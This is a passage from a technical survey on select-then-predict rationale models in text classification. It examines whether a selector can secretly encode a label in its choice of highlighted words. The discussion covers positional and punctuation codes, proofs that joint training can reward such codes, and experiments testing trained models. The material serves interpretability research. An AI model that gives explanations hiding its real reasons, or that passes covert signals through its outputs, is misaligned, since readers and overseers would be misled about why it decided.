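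This is strong evidence that trained networks can hide a deciding feature without anyone planning it. However, the researchers designed the data to contain a feature of the right kind, and reviews are messier than eleven random numbers. The experiment doesn't show how often text models do the same.

Pointing out that hidden decisions are merely possible also weakens the supporters' case. Select-then-predict models were attractive because nobody would have to test which words mattered. If supporters answer critics by saying that a particular selector probably hasn't made the decision, someone has to test that selector, and the advantage over after-the-fact explanations shrinks.

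### The full-text classifier inside FRESH

The published method FRESH shares one part of the construction by Zheng and colleagues. It selects words using scores from a full-text classifier, so a network has already worked out a label before the words are selected, as in the word-counting model.

So users of FRESH can't assume the model selects first and decides afterwards. By the time the rule picks "acting is superb", the first network has already computed everything needed to label the review. If it tends to score praise higher when it leans toward a positive label, and criticism higher when it leans toward a negative one, FRESH will behave much like the disguised model.

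The scores don't necessarily pass on the label. The researchers, not the training process, chose the rule that turns scores into a rationale. The number of selected words is a fixed share of the text, so it can't signal the label the way one word or two did. The first network also finishes training before the predictor exists, so the two can't develop a shared code. The predictor could still learn to use any pattern that happens to be in the selections, but the first network's training doesn't reward putting one there.

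In the word-counting model, the predictor always recovers the full-text label. FRESH's predictor does not on the single-sentence reviews, where even the best version scored well below the full-text classifier, so at least some of the first network's correct decisions never reached the predictor. On the long film reviews, the two scores were almost equal. This is what one would expect if the selection conveyed the first network's decision, but also if a rationale of over 200 words contained enough real evidence.

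## The view that the fault lies in what readers take a highlight to mean

Supporters and critics of select-then-predict models mostly agree that the predictor receives only the selected words and that the selector has already read everything. Jacovi and Goldberg accept both points but think the dispute shows that "faithful" is too weak a standard. A rationale can accurately reflect the steps a model took and still mislead readers, because they also infer what those steps were for.

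### What happened and what it was for

Two terms from research on how people explain behaviour are central to this view. Causal attribution means working out which chain of events led to an outcome. Social attribution means reading a purpose or belief into that chain. In "She drank the water because she was thirsty", the first clause describes an event and the second adds the purpose.

People see purposes even in things that have none. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers attributed emotions and intentions to simple animated shapes. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation program always makes "doctor" masculine may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

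For the film review, the causal part of the explanation is that the selector read twelve words and passed on "acting is superb", and the predictor output "positive" from that phrase. That account is accurate whatever the selector was doing, but a reader may add that the model summarised the review before judging it, or that it was looking for support for a judgement it had already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the model behaves as readers assume. In their view, select-then-predict rationales are faithful but not aligned.

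There is some evidence that readers misinterpret explanations in this way. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), in which laypeople rated a coloured word's importance to a model, points out that people can misunderstand importance scores that are entirely faithful. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the colouring of other words can change how important people think a given word was. Both studies used graded colours, so they are only indirect evidence about rationales, where each word is either included or left out.

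Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that readers fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. Suppose a model labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and highlights "Mexican". The highlight doesn't show whether the country or the type of food influenced the label. One reader may assume it was the country and expect the model to react differently to "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another may assume it was the type of food and expect the model to react differently to "Best fish I've ever had!"

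### Eight readings of a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could attach to a highlight. They group the reasonable ones into two kinds of behaviour: summarising a text before deciding and giving evidence for a decision already made.

| Possible claim | Summary before deciding | Evidence for a prior decision |
|---|---|---|
| The words support the decision | | ✓ |
| The model chose the words after deciding | | ✓ |
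| The words are enough to reach the decision | ✓ | ✓ |
| The model chose the words without regard to the decision | ✓ | |
| The model chose the words before deciding | ✓ | |
| The words include everything that informed the decision | ✓ | |
| The pattern of selected positions is enough for the predictor | | |
| The words explain nothing | | |

Readers are unlikely to expect either of the last two, but these describe failures such as the word-counting model.

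According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a select-then-predict model guarantees none of the six reasonable claims. If the model works as claimed, it selects the rationale before it makes a decision, so the rationale can't be evidence for a decision already made. The summary reading fits this order better, but it requires that the selector has not already made a decision. Because training rewards the selector for correct labels, it may make a hidden decision before selecting, and the chain becomes predict-select-predict. In that case, the selector chooses the words based on a decision already made, and they may leave out what informed that decision, as "disappointed" left out "Iran".

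The claim that the highlighted words are enough to reach the decision is true of this predictor, which output "negative" from "disappointed" alone. But the word was enough only because this selector mostly passes it on when other words have already indicated a negative label. The claim is false if a reader takes it to mean that "disappointed" justifies the label by itself.

Readers could correctly take a highlight as a summary if the selector really summarised the text and had no access to the task, but Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no such model. Such a model would probably lose accuracy, since a summary written without knowing the question can easily omit the answer. They already attribute existing models' loss of accuracy to imperfect summarising, whereas people can highlight their reasons without making worse decisions.

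The paper reaches the eight claims by argument, not by surveying readers. It accepts that expectations vary with the task and use, so it doesn't establish how many people would read a given rationale as a summary and how many as evidence.

### Why a more convincing highlight is not a cure

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against demanding rationales that people find plausible, even as a remedy for a model whose rationale is a single full stop. People sometimes give explanations to persuade, but someone who asks an AI system for its reasons wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct, even when it is. When the decision is wrong, a rationale designed to convince makes an innocent mistake look more like a deliberate lie, so they consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem.

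Their "Iran" example shows the danger, because training on human-marked rationales rewarded the selector for leaving "Iran" out of the highlight. The disguised model of Zheng and colleagues would also do well on any test of plausibility, since its lists of praise or criticism look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather let users follow the model's steps and judge whether those steps were reasonable.

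### Deciding first, in the open

Their alternative is predict-select-verify, which makes the early decision official:

1. Predict: the predictor reads the full text and outputs a label, ŷ = p(x).
2. Select: the selector proposes a highlight h.
3. Verify: the same predictor reads only the highlight, which passes if p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

The predictor reads all twelve words of the film review and outputs "positive". The selector then proposes "acting is superb" as the highlight. This highlight passes because the predictor outputs "positive" again from those three words. The highlight "slow at first" would presumably fail.

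As in the disguised model, a decision based on the full text comes before the selection. But here the user knows the order, and there is no separately trained predictor that could learn a private code. The selector can't cause a decision that has already been made, and accuracy doesn't suffer, because the label comes from the full text. The highlight is then, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, text that the predictor treats as evidence for a decision it has already made.

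This change removes the guarantee that attracted people to select-then-predict models. Every word now reaches the network that makes the decision, so no one can claim that "slow at first" was excluded.

Usually many highlights would pass, so the selector needs a way to choose a useful one. Jacovi and Goldberg draw on research on contrastive explanation, according to which a "why" question usually has an unspoken "rather than". "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. An explanation of a label should likewise show why the model chose it over a particular alternative.

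The contrastive procedure starts with a highlight h from which the predictor outputs the other label. It then looks for the shortest longer highlight that contains h and restores the original label:

h_c = the shortest highlight that adds at least one word to h and satisfies p(h_c ⊙ x) = p(x)

The added words are the explanation. In one example from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the model labeled an article headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit" as science and technology instead of business. Given only the body, it correctly chose business. Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the wrong label.

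A developer learns from this that the body supports the right answer and that a single headline word can overturn it. The body already mentions Siemens once, so the presence of the company's name alone can't be what changes the label. This is more informative than a highlight that just supports "science and technology". However, Jacovi and Goldberg picked their examples by hand from the model's errors and didn't measure how often the method helps.

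### What a passing highlight establishes

A toy classifier shows how little the verification step can establish. Suppose it scores "slow" as −2, "superb" as +1, "moving" as +3 and every other word as 0, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero.

| Words given to the classifier | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | +2 | positive |
| "superb" alone | +1 | positive |
| "moving" alone | +3 | positive |
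| Review without "superb" | +1 | positive |
| Review without "moving" | −1 | negative |

"Superb" and "moving" both pass, but the label depends on "moving" and would have been the same without "superb". A user who gets the highlight "superb" learns something true about the classifier, but not what the label depends on.

The "Iran" problem can return in the same way. The predictor could label the full review negative because of "Iran" and then confirm "disappointed" as a passing highlight. The contrastive version is more likely to catch this. If "interesting movie" alone gives "positive" and adding "Iran" gives "negative", the search can find "Iran", provided it reports every shortest addition rather than just one.

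A trained network can reach the same decision from any one of several separate highlights. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) repeatedly masked the word that mattered least to a network's output until they found a small set of words that was enough for the decision. They then masked that set and started again. In one beer review that a network had judged positive about aroma, they found three sets with no words in common, each sufficient on its own. They propose reporting all the sets, since the network no longer reaches the decision once all of them are masked.

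A highlight can also pass and still be useless. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the word "nice" from the long book-holder review would be trivial evidence even under predict-select-verify. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found more extreme cases by deleting the least important words as long as the model's answer stayed the same. When they cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", a model answering from a passage on Nikola Tesla gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 out of 100 on a sample of such shortened questions, down from 81 on the full versions.

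Jacovi and Goldberg count this experiment as a successful use of their approach for debugging, because it shows that the model barely needs the question. That is fair for developers, but "did" doesn't help a user who wants to know why the model gave this answer. Feng and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the model to be less certain about such fragments. The average shortened question then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions.

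How much it means for a highlight to pass a sufficiency test also depends on what replaces the missing words. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to output a label and a set of words sufficient for it. One version required the label to stay the same when blanks replaced all the other words, and a stricter version required this when random words replaced them.

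| Task | Replacement | Share of text kept | Texts whose label survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | blanks | 29% | 98% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | random words | 50% | 96% |
| Logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) | blanks | 39% | 96% |
| Logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) | random words | 54% | 95% |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all four cases. But a highlight that covers half a review doesn't explain much, so the stricter check removes most of the brevity that made highlights attractive. Bassan and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with blanks, so no known method is fast on every long text. Jacovi and Goldberg used brute-force search.

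### Texts with holes, and reasons that come late

One of Zheng and colleagues' two objections to predict-select-verify is that the verification step gives the predictor texts with most of the words masked. The predictor's output may be arbitrary if such texts are unlike anything in its training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, develop this worry using the idea of social misalignment. Suppose someone trains a network to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by masking it. The training data contained no lone masks, so the network's output for one depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data, but this one partly reflects those chance factors.

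The remedy is to include masked texts in training. When Hase and colleagues did so, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found no loss on ordinary text. On completely masked texts, conventionally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common label, and training on masked texts fixed this.

Jacovi and Goldberg included randomly highlighted texts in their predictor's training data, so the objection has less force against their model than Zheng and colleagues suggest. It still has some force, because a search through thousands of candidate highlights can turn up odd fragments that random masking rarely produces.

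The other objection concerns the order of the steps. Zheng and colleagues think that a rationale should come before the decision, with the selector collecting evidence for every label and the predictor weighing it. Under predict-select-verify, an opaque full-text classifier does all the weighing, and the selector picks the highlight afterwards. Similarly, an official who decides a case first can usually find a supporting paragraph in the file afterwards.

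Jacovi and Goldberg reasonably reply that a select-then-predict model may not really select its evidence before it decides. A highlight openly chosen after the decision is better than one wrongly presented as chosen before it. But this defends the honesty of their method more than its usefulness. Selecting the evidence before deciding is still more informative, if anyone can enforce that order. Their method, predict-select-verify, is closer to the after-the-fact methods that select-then-predict models were supposed to replace, but it adds a check that the highlight can support the label.

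### What to disclose, and to whom

Shanklin and colleagues (2026) start from Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint that faithfulness is "vague and incomplete". Everyone agrees that an explanation must match the model's behaviour, but highlighted words don't specify what has to match. A highlight could mean that the label depends on those words or that those words are enough for the label. In the toy classifier, "superb" is a faithful explanation only in the second sense.

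Testing the general idea requires choosing which altered inputs to try, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about explanations that language models give of their own answers, counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that this kind of test won't necessarily detect a dominant selector.

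Jacovi and Goldberg would settle what a highlight means by asking what readers assume. Shanklin and colleagues look at the setting, including the rules on disclosure and the purposes disclosure serves. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". Its purposes include discouraging discrimination, helping applicants improve, and letting them correct errors in their records.

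Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a method called Baseline Shapley. It takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference profile and divides it among the applicant's factors. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. In the last column below, the lender refuses anyone with a total above 6, a limit added here for illustration.

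| Factor | Share under Baseline Shapley | Total if this factor alone is corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | approved |
| High use of credit | 2 | 5.5 | approved |
| Late payments | 3 | 6.5 | refused |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | refused |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries. Correcting either of these alone wouldn't get the loan approved, but correcting either of the unnamed factors would. If the lender's record of credit use, one of the unnamed factors, is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The verification step of predict-select-verify would reject this notice because the two named factors add up to 5.5, which isn't enough for a refusal. Any set of factors that passes must include both of the unnamed ones.

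Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be counted as contributing to the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask whoever chooses the test to justify it for the people who will rely on the explanation, rather than proposing a replacement rule. An applicant needs to know what to fix or check, whereas someone looking for discrimination needs to know whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

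## How the choice of words can carry the answer

In the word-counting model of Zheng and colleagues, the selector passed the label to the predictor through the number of words it picked, one or two. That code is easy to spot and forbid, but there are so many ways to pick a few words from a text that a selector has plenty of other codes available.

### How much a selection can hold

Suppose a selector has to pick exactly 4 words from a text of 20. The number of possible selections is

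20! / (4! × 16!) = 4,845.

If the predictor can tell all 4,845 selections apart, the choice alone can convey log₂ 4,845 ≈ 12 bits, whatever the words mean. A positive-or-negative label needs only 1 bit. The selector could reserve about half of the selections for each label and still have over 2,400 to choose from, so it could probably find one that looks reasonable.

If the four words must be adjacent, 17 selections remain, or about 4 bits, which is still more than enough to carry the answer. Longer texts allow more selections. A beer review of 145 words, the average in Lei and colleagues' experiments, contains 132 different stretches of 14 words.

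These numbers are upper limits. Keeping rationales short can't prevent a selector from encoding the answer in its choice of words, but the capacity to do so doesn't show that any model does. A selector that uses no code also picks different words from different texts.

Fixing the number of selected words prevents that number from carrying the answer, but other features of the selection can still carry it. The last column of this table is for a predictor that receives the selected words joined together, with no blanks where the other words were.

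| What the selector varies | Example of a code | Fixed number of words | Fixed number, no blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | one word for positive, two for negative | closed | closed |
| Position | the first word for one label, the last word for the other | open | mostly closed |
| Spacing | adjacent words for positive, scattered words for negative | open | mostly closed |
| Choice of word | a full stop for positive, a comma for negative | open | open |

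The position code comes from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which also mentions the punctuation code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes the punctuation code too, with a single comma or full stop as the entire rationale. Joining the words doesn't prevent the punctuation code, since nearly every review contains both symbols. It doesn't fully prevent the position code either, because a capital letter can reveal the first word of a review.

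Many models, including that of Liu and colleagues, don't strictly fix the number of selected words, but only penalise the distance from a target share. If the target is 10% of a 145-word review, or 14.5 words, selecting 14 words incurs the same penalty as selecting 15. A selector could therefore pick 14 words for one label and 15 for the other without increasing its penalty.

### Defining encoding

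To check whether a selection carries the answer, compare two probabilities:

P(label | the words)

P(label | the words, and the selector chose exactly these)

If 1,000 reviews all begin with "The" and half of them are positive, the first word doesn't help to predict the label, and the probability of "positive" given that word is 0.5. But suppose the selector can classify reviews by itself, with 95% accuracy on both positive and negative ones. It selects only the first word if it classifies the review as positive, and only the last word otherwise. It therefore selects "The" in 475 positive reviews and 25 negative ones, so the probability of "positive" given that the selector chose "The" is 475/500 = 0.95.

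The predictor can be 95% accurate when its only evidence for a positive label is the word "The". The choice of word conveys about 0.71 bits of the 1-bit label, even though the word itself is uninformative.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this comparison into a definition. They treat an explanation as a pair, made up of a mask h and the words a at the selected positions. Anyone who receives this pair learns that the text has the words a at those positions, and also that the selector chose those positions. The explanation is encoding if the label still depends on the selector's choice once the words are known:

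P(y | words at h are a, s(x) = h) ≠ P(y | words at h are a)

This must happen for a set of explanations with a probability above zero. Puli and colleagues prove that it happens exactly when the selected words don't determine whether the selector would choose them and the label's probability depends on whether it did. In the example, the selector chooses "The" in half of the reviews. The share of positive reviews is 0.95 when it does and 0.05 when it doesn't.

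The definition also covers the dominant selector that passed on "disappointed". Here the word does carry some evidence, and the selection adds to it.

Puli and colleagues call cases like "The" position-based encoding. They also describe prediction-based encoding, which is harder to notice. Suppose a review reads, "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can use "not great" to predict that the review is negative and then select "terrible", because that word is more common in negative reviews. The rationale looks convincing, but "terrible" describes the day, not the movie. Zheng and colleagues' disguised model did much the same when it picked the most negative words after predicting a negative label.

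If an explanation isn't encoding, the two probabilities are equal, and Puli and colleagues say it has a "what you see is what you get" property. When such a rationale predicts the label well, readers know that the selected words themselves predict it. The property doesn't make a rationale useful, though. A selector that picks the first three words of every review also has it, because its choice never varies and so reveals nothing.

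The definition also counts some well-behaved selectors as encoding. For example, a selector might pass on every opinion word in a review. Of 1,000 reviews with the word "superb", 800 are positive. In 700 of the 1,000 it is the only opinion word, and 665 of those are positive. A review containing "superb" therefore has a 0.80 probability of being positive, but one whose rationale is just "superb" has a probability of 665/700 = 0.95, because the rationale also shows that the review contained no complaints. This selector encodes under the definition, although it does what Zheng and colleagues wanted from an unbiased evidence collector. Encoding therefore does not prove that the selector made the decision. The size and source of the gap between the two probabilities matter.

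In these examples, y is the true label. Puli and colleagues point out that y can equally be a model's output, which is the relevant choice for explaining the model's decision rather than the data.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define two kinds of leakage in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*. A selector has label leakage if, given the values it selected, knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the label. It has feature leakage if, given the same values, knowing this changes the probability of the values it left out.

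Their example has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label that is the sum of the two. Think of two critics who each vote 1 for a good film or 0 for a bad one:

| Votes | What the selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | first vote: 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | second vote: 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | second vote: 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can always get the label right, even though the label is the sum of two votes and it never receives more than one. By itself, a first vote of 1 leaves the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector sends the first vote only when both votes are 1, so the selection reveals that the label is 2 (label leakage) and that the second vote was 1 (feature leakage).

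Label leakage in this sense is nearly the same as encoding. Some other work uses the term for explanation methods that have access to the true label, which Puli and colleagues treat as a separate problem. Feature leakage is broader. Suppose a selector keeps the first word of a review if the last word has an even number of letters, and the second word otherwise. If that number is unrelated to the rating, the selection gives information about the last word but not about the label. Puli and colleagues use a similar case, a selection driven by random noise, to show that their definition excludes such irrelevant information.

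Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated. The noise example shows that this fails when the leaked feature is irrelevant, although a selector probably learns to react to few irrelevant words. Label leakage does imply feature leakage for any selector that sees only the text. If its choice of words reveals more about the label than the selected words do, the extra information must come from words it left out.

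Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected values alone. For a selector that involves no chance, this means

if s(x) = h and h ⊙ x = h ⊙ x′, then s(x′) = h.

Under this condition, no unselected word could change the whole model's output, which is the guarantee that critics of select-then-predict models find missing. If the selector picks "acting is superb" from the film review, it must pick the same phrase after someone changes "moving" to "dreadful", since the selected words are still there. The predictor then receives the same input and outputs the same label.

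But preventing leakage severely restricts the selector. Suppose a selector must pick exactly one word, and any word can appear in any position. It picks position 8 in text A and position 2 in text B. Text C has A's word in position 8 and B's word in position 2. A selector without leakage must then pick position 8 in C, because C matches A there, and also position 2, because C matches B there. It can't pick both, so it has to pick the same position in every text, whatever the words are. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove this for selectors that involve chance as well, and even their own leak-free method has to make its first pick without regard to the words.

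Not every combination of words occurs in real language, so the proof doesn't apply exactly to reviews. The conflict remains, because a review can contain both "superb" and "dreadful", and a selector limited to one word must omit the other. A selector that searches the whole text for the most telling words will therefore leak something about the rest of the text.

### Why joint training can reward a code

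Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the usual training objective can actively favour encoding. They consider a selector and a predictor that train together to predict the label well while selecting few features, which can be words, pixels or medical measurements. Their result needs these conditions:

- The input fully determines the label.
- There are no more possible labels than input positions.
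- Every additional selected feature raises the penalty.
- The predictor can tell which positions the selector chose.

Under these conditions, a model that does as well as possible on its training objective selects at most one feature from each input.

The proof constructs a code that assigns each label its own position. The selector computes the label from the whole input and selects the feature in the matching position. The predictor ignores the feature's value and infers the label from its position. The predictions are perfect, so no other selection could improve them, and selecting more than one feature would only increase the penalty.

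With two labels, the code can have an even lower penalty. The selector selects no words for one label and only the first word for the other. With the penalties used earlier for the film review, the average penalty is 1.5λ₁ if the labels are equally common, compared with 7λ₁ for selecting "acting is superb".

The label of a review is rarely certain, so Jethani and colleagues add a version in which each selection stands for a set of probabilities instead of a single label. A 145-word text has 1 + 145 + 10,440 = 10,586 possible selections of at most two words, enough to convey any probability from 0% to 100% to two decimal places. This version proves that such a code exists, but not that training favours it over every alternative.

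A trained model came close to this extreme. Jethani and colleagues applied L2X, one of the joint methods that Ellinson and colleagues later tested, to a standard collection of handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel from each 784-pixel image. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the full image. The position of one pixel can carry 9.6 bits of information, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits.

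The pixels themselves provided almost no evidence of which digit was shown. EVAL-X, an evaluation network that learned from random selections and so could not learn the code, identified only 11.4% of the digits from the same pixels, compared with about 10% for guessing.

L2X selects a fixed number of pixels, which is set in advance. Jethani and colleagues set it to one, the smallest number that kept accuracy within 5% of the full-image network. This makes the result more relevant to text models with a fixed rationale length, since the selector learned to encode the answer in its choice of pixel without being able to vary how many it selected.

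### Leaving out what decides which evidence matters

Jethani and colleagues also examine rationales that contain real evidence but omit part of the reason. Their example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. One input is troponin, a blood measurement that indicates heart injury. Images of the heart are the most informative evidence when troponin is abnormal, but when it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is called a control-flow feature because it determines which other features matter.

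A jointly trained selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, then leave the value out. The predictor does just as well without it, because it receives a chest X-ray only when troponin is normal. A doctor who sees only the X-ray wouldn't know that the blood test affected the prediction.

Jethani and colleagues prove that omitting the control-flow features scores better on the training objective if the data follow a branching process and each branch uses a different set of features. The proof compares a selector that passes on the control-flow features and the evidence for the relevant branch with one that passes on only the evidence. Both allow equally good predictions, since the set of selected features identifies the branch. The second selector scores better because its penalty is smaller. The complete explanation is therefore not the best solution, although some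 other code might score better than both.

Puli and colleagues call this marginal encoding, and they construct reviews in which it can occur. Here is a pair of that kind, with the words that a selector of this type would pass on:

| Review | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| My day was awful and the movie was lovely. That is it. | lovely | positive |
| My day was awful and the movie was lovely. Oh wait, reverse the adjectives. | awful | negative |

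Both rationales are relevant, because each word describes the movie, but neither includes the second sentence, which determines the label. Suppose the two adjectives are independent, each is equally likely to be good or bad, and half of the reviews reverse them. If the first adjective is "awful", the review is negative with probability 0.75. Once we know the selector chose that adjective, the probability is 1.

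Trained models don't always omit these features. Jethani and colleagues tested several joint methods on three artificial datasets of the kind that Ellinson and colleagues later used, where the sign of one number always matters. If training had worked perfectly, models with a penalty that grows with the number of features selected would never have selected that number. INVASE, which has such a penalty, selected it for between 38% and 47% of examples, depending on the dataset, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete training. L2X selected it for between 24% and 62%. L2X has a fixed quota, so it can include the number without a penalty when the quota is large enough.

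The proof requires each branch to use different features, because otherwise the selected features wouldn't reveal the branch. Ellinson and colleagues' proof, which covered the shop that sells ice cream only on warm days, doesn't need this condition, because there the feature's absence is the signal. Their proof also allows any number of labels and applies to numerical ratings as well as categories. It shows that a selector can omit a feature like temperature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs. If 70% of days are warm, temperature can be missing from 70% of the explanations without any loss of accuracy.

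### How far the proofs apply to text

Jethani and colleagues' result about selecting at most one feature carries over to text only in part.

| Assumption | Text classifiers |
|---|---|
| No more labels than positions | Almost always true, with a few labels and dozens or hundreds of words |
| The input determines the label | Only roughly true, since readers can disagree about a review |
| Each extra word raises the penalty | True for Lei and colleagues' model, but not for models with a fixed or target length |
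| The predictor can see which positions were selected | True if blanks mark the missing words |
| Training finds the best solution | Not guaranteed |

The proof also assumes that the selector can work out the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* identifies this as the condition under which any model of this type may fail. Text selectors usually meet this condition, because they read the whole text and are often the same kind of network as ordinary classifiers.

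The penalty makes the biggest difference. Training does not reward a model that must select 10% of a review for cutting its rationale down to one word, but it can still reward the use of a code. Suppose a classifier reaches 95% accuracy with the full text, but only 85% with the best possible 10% of the words, taken at face value. A selector that encodes its own verdict in its choice of words can bring the predictor up to 95% with a rationale of the same length, so the code has a lower training loss. If the selected words, taken at face value, are enough for 95%, selecting them for their meaning and using the code have the same loss, and the objective favours neither.

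The proofs also describe the end of training, not how a model gets there. Training doesn't push a selector to pick full stops for positive reviews until the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, and it doesn't push the predictor to do so until the selector picks them that way.

Liu and colleagues explain how the two networks could get past this problem. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to pick a full stop in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. The predictor learns that a full stop makes a positive label slightly more likely. The selector then gets a better score for picking full stops in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, so the next count might be 75 to 25, and the predictor relies on the full stop even more. But the full stop has to compete with real evidence such as the word "superb", which helps the predictor from the start, whereas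 a full stop becomes useful only after the selector has begun to pick it more often for one label.

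## Whether trained text models hide decisions in their selections

Researchers can't determine by proof how often a trained selector uses full stops as signals instead of picking "superb" for its meaning, so they have tested trained models directly. Many of their results can also be explained without such signals.

### Guessing the label from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg studied models trained in three ways: the joint training of Lei and colleagues, a later "relaxed" variant that allows words to be partly selected during training, and FRESH. For each model, they trained a separate classifier to guess the model's label from the mask alone, without the words.

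| Percentage of labels guessed | Chance | Joint training | Relaxed joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences (SST-2) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 50 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics (20News) | 5 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

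Nearly all the masks revealed something about the label, but not much. If both labels are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, 69.1% accuracy corresponds to about 0.11 bits of a 1-bit label. The imaginary selector that picked "The" from positive reviews conveyed 0.71 bits. A stronger classifier might have recovered more from the same masks.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. A selector with no hidden code could produce the same numbers. Suppose that 350 of 500 positive reviews give their verdict at the end, while only 150 of 500 negative ones do, and the rest give it at the start. A selector that always picks the verdict will then select words near the end mostly from positive reviews. Someone who saw only the masks could guess "positive" for every late selection and "negative" for every early one and be right 70% of the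 time, yet the predictor might rely entirely on what the words mean.

The comparison with chance can also overstate how much a model's selections reveal about its decisions. If a model labels 60% of reviews positive, always guessing "positive" is right 60% of the time without using the mask. And a mask is as long as its text, so it reveals the length of the review, which may be related to the label.

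FRESH is a useful comparison because its two networks can't develop a shared code. Its masks still beat chance on all six datasets, which suggests that ordinary correlations account for part of the effect. On IMDB, joint training scored 15 points higher than FRESH, and a code could explain some of that gap. But FRESH always keeps a fixed share of the text, while a jointly trained selector can keep more of some reviews than others. A selector without a code would do that too if some reviews contained more opinions.

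In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a classifier only the total length of each rationale and its counts of commas, full stops, dashes, some other symbols, and capital letters. They compared it with a classifier that received the same information about the full text.

| Percentage of labels guessed | Counts from full text | Joint training | Relaxed joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
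| AG News | 41.4 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| IMDB | 51.2 | 57.8 | – | 52.5 |
| Elec | 56.4 | 60.4 | – | 57.7 |
| 20News | 8.9 | – | 9.7 | 12.5 |

The full text is a better baseline than chance, since news about different topics may already be punctuated differently. The rationales always revealed more than the full text, by about 1 to 7 points. But a selector that isn't hiding decisions could also produce this gap. If it picks the names of teams and players from sports articles, those rationales will have more capital letters than others.

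Neither experiment tested whether changing the mask or the punctuation, while keeping the other words the same, changes the label, so neither shows that a predictor uses either one.

### Swapping words that should make no difference

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can understand how a selector chooses words. They trained one model using Lei and colleagues' method and another using relaxed joint training, both on single-sentence film reviews with five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. The models selected just under a quarter of the words and reached 43% and 47% accuracy.

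They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, for example "piece" with "slice" in "A pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking." BERT proposed 30 words that would fit the sentence, and they used only those that a dictionary of synonyms also listed. Five graduate students checked 100 of the swaps. They judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the old rationale was still adequate in all 91.

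A sensible selector should therefore usually keep its selection. The table covers only swaps after which the model still gave the same label.

| | Joint training | Relaxed joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that changed the selection | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Swaps that changed it by more than one word | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| Share of changes that fell on the swapped word | 78.3% | 29.6% |

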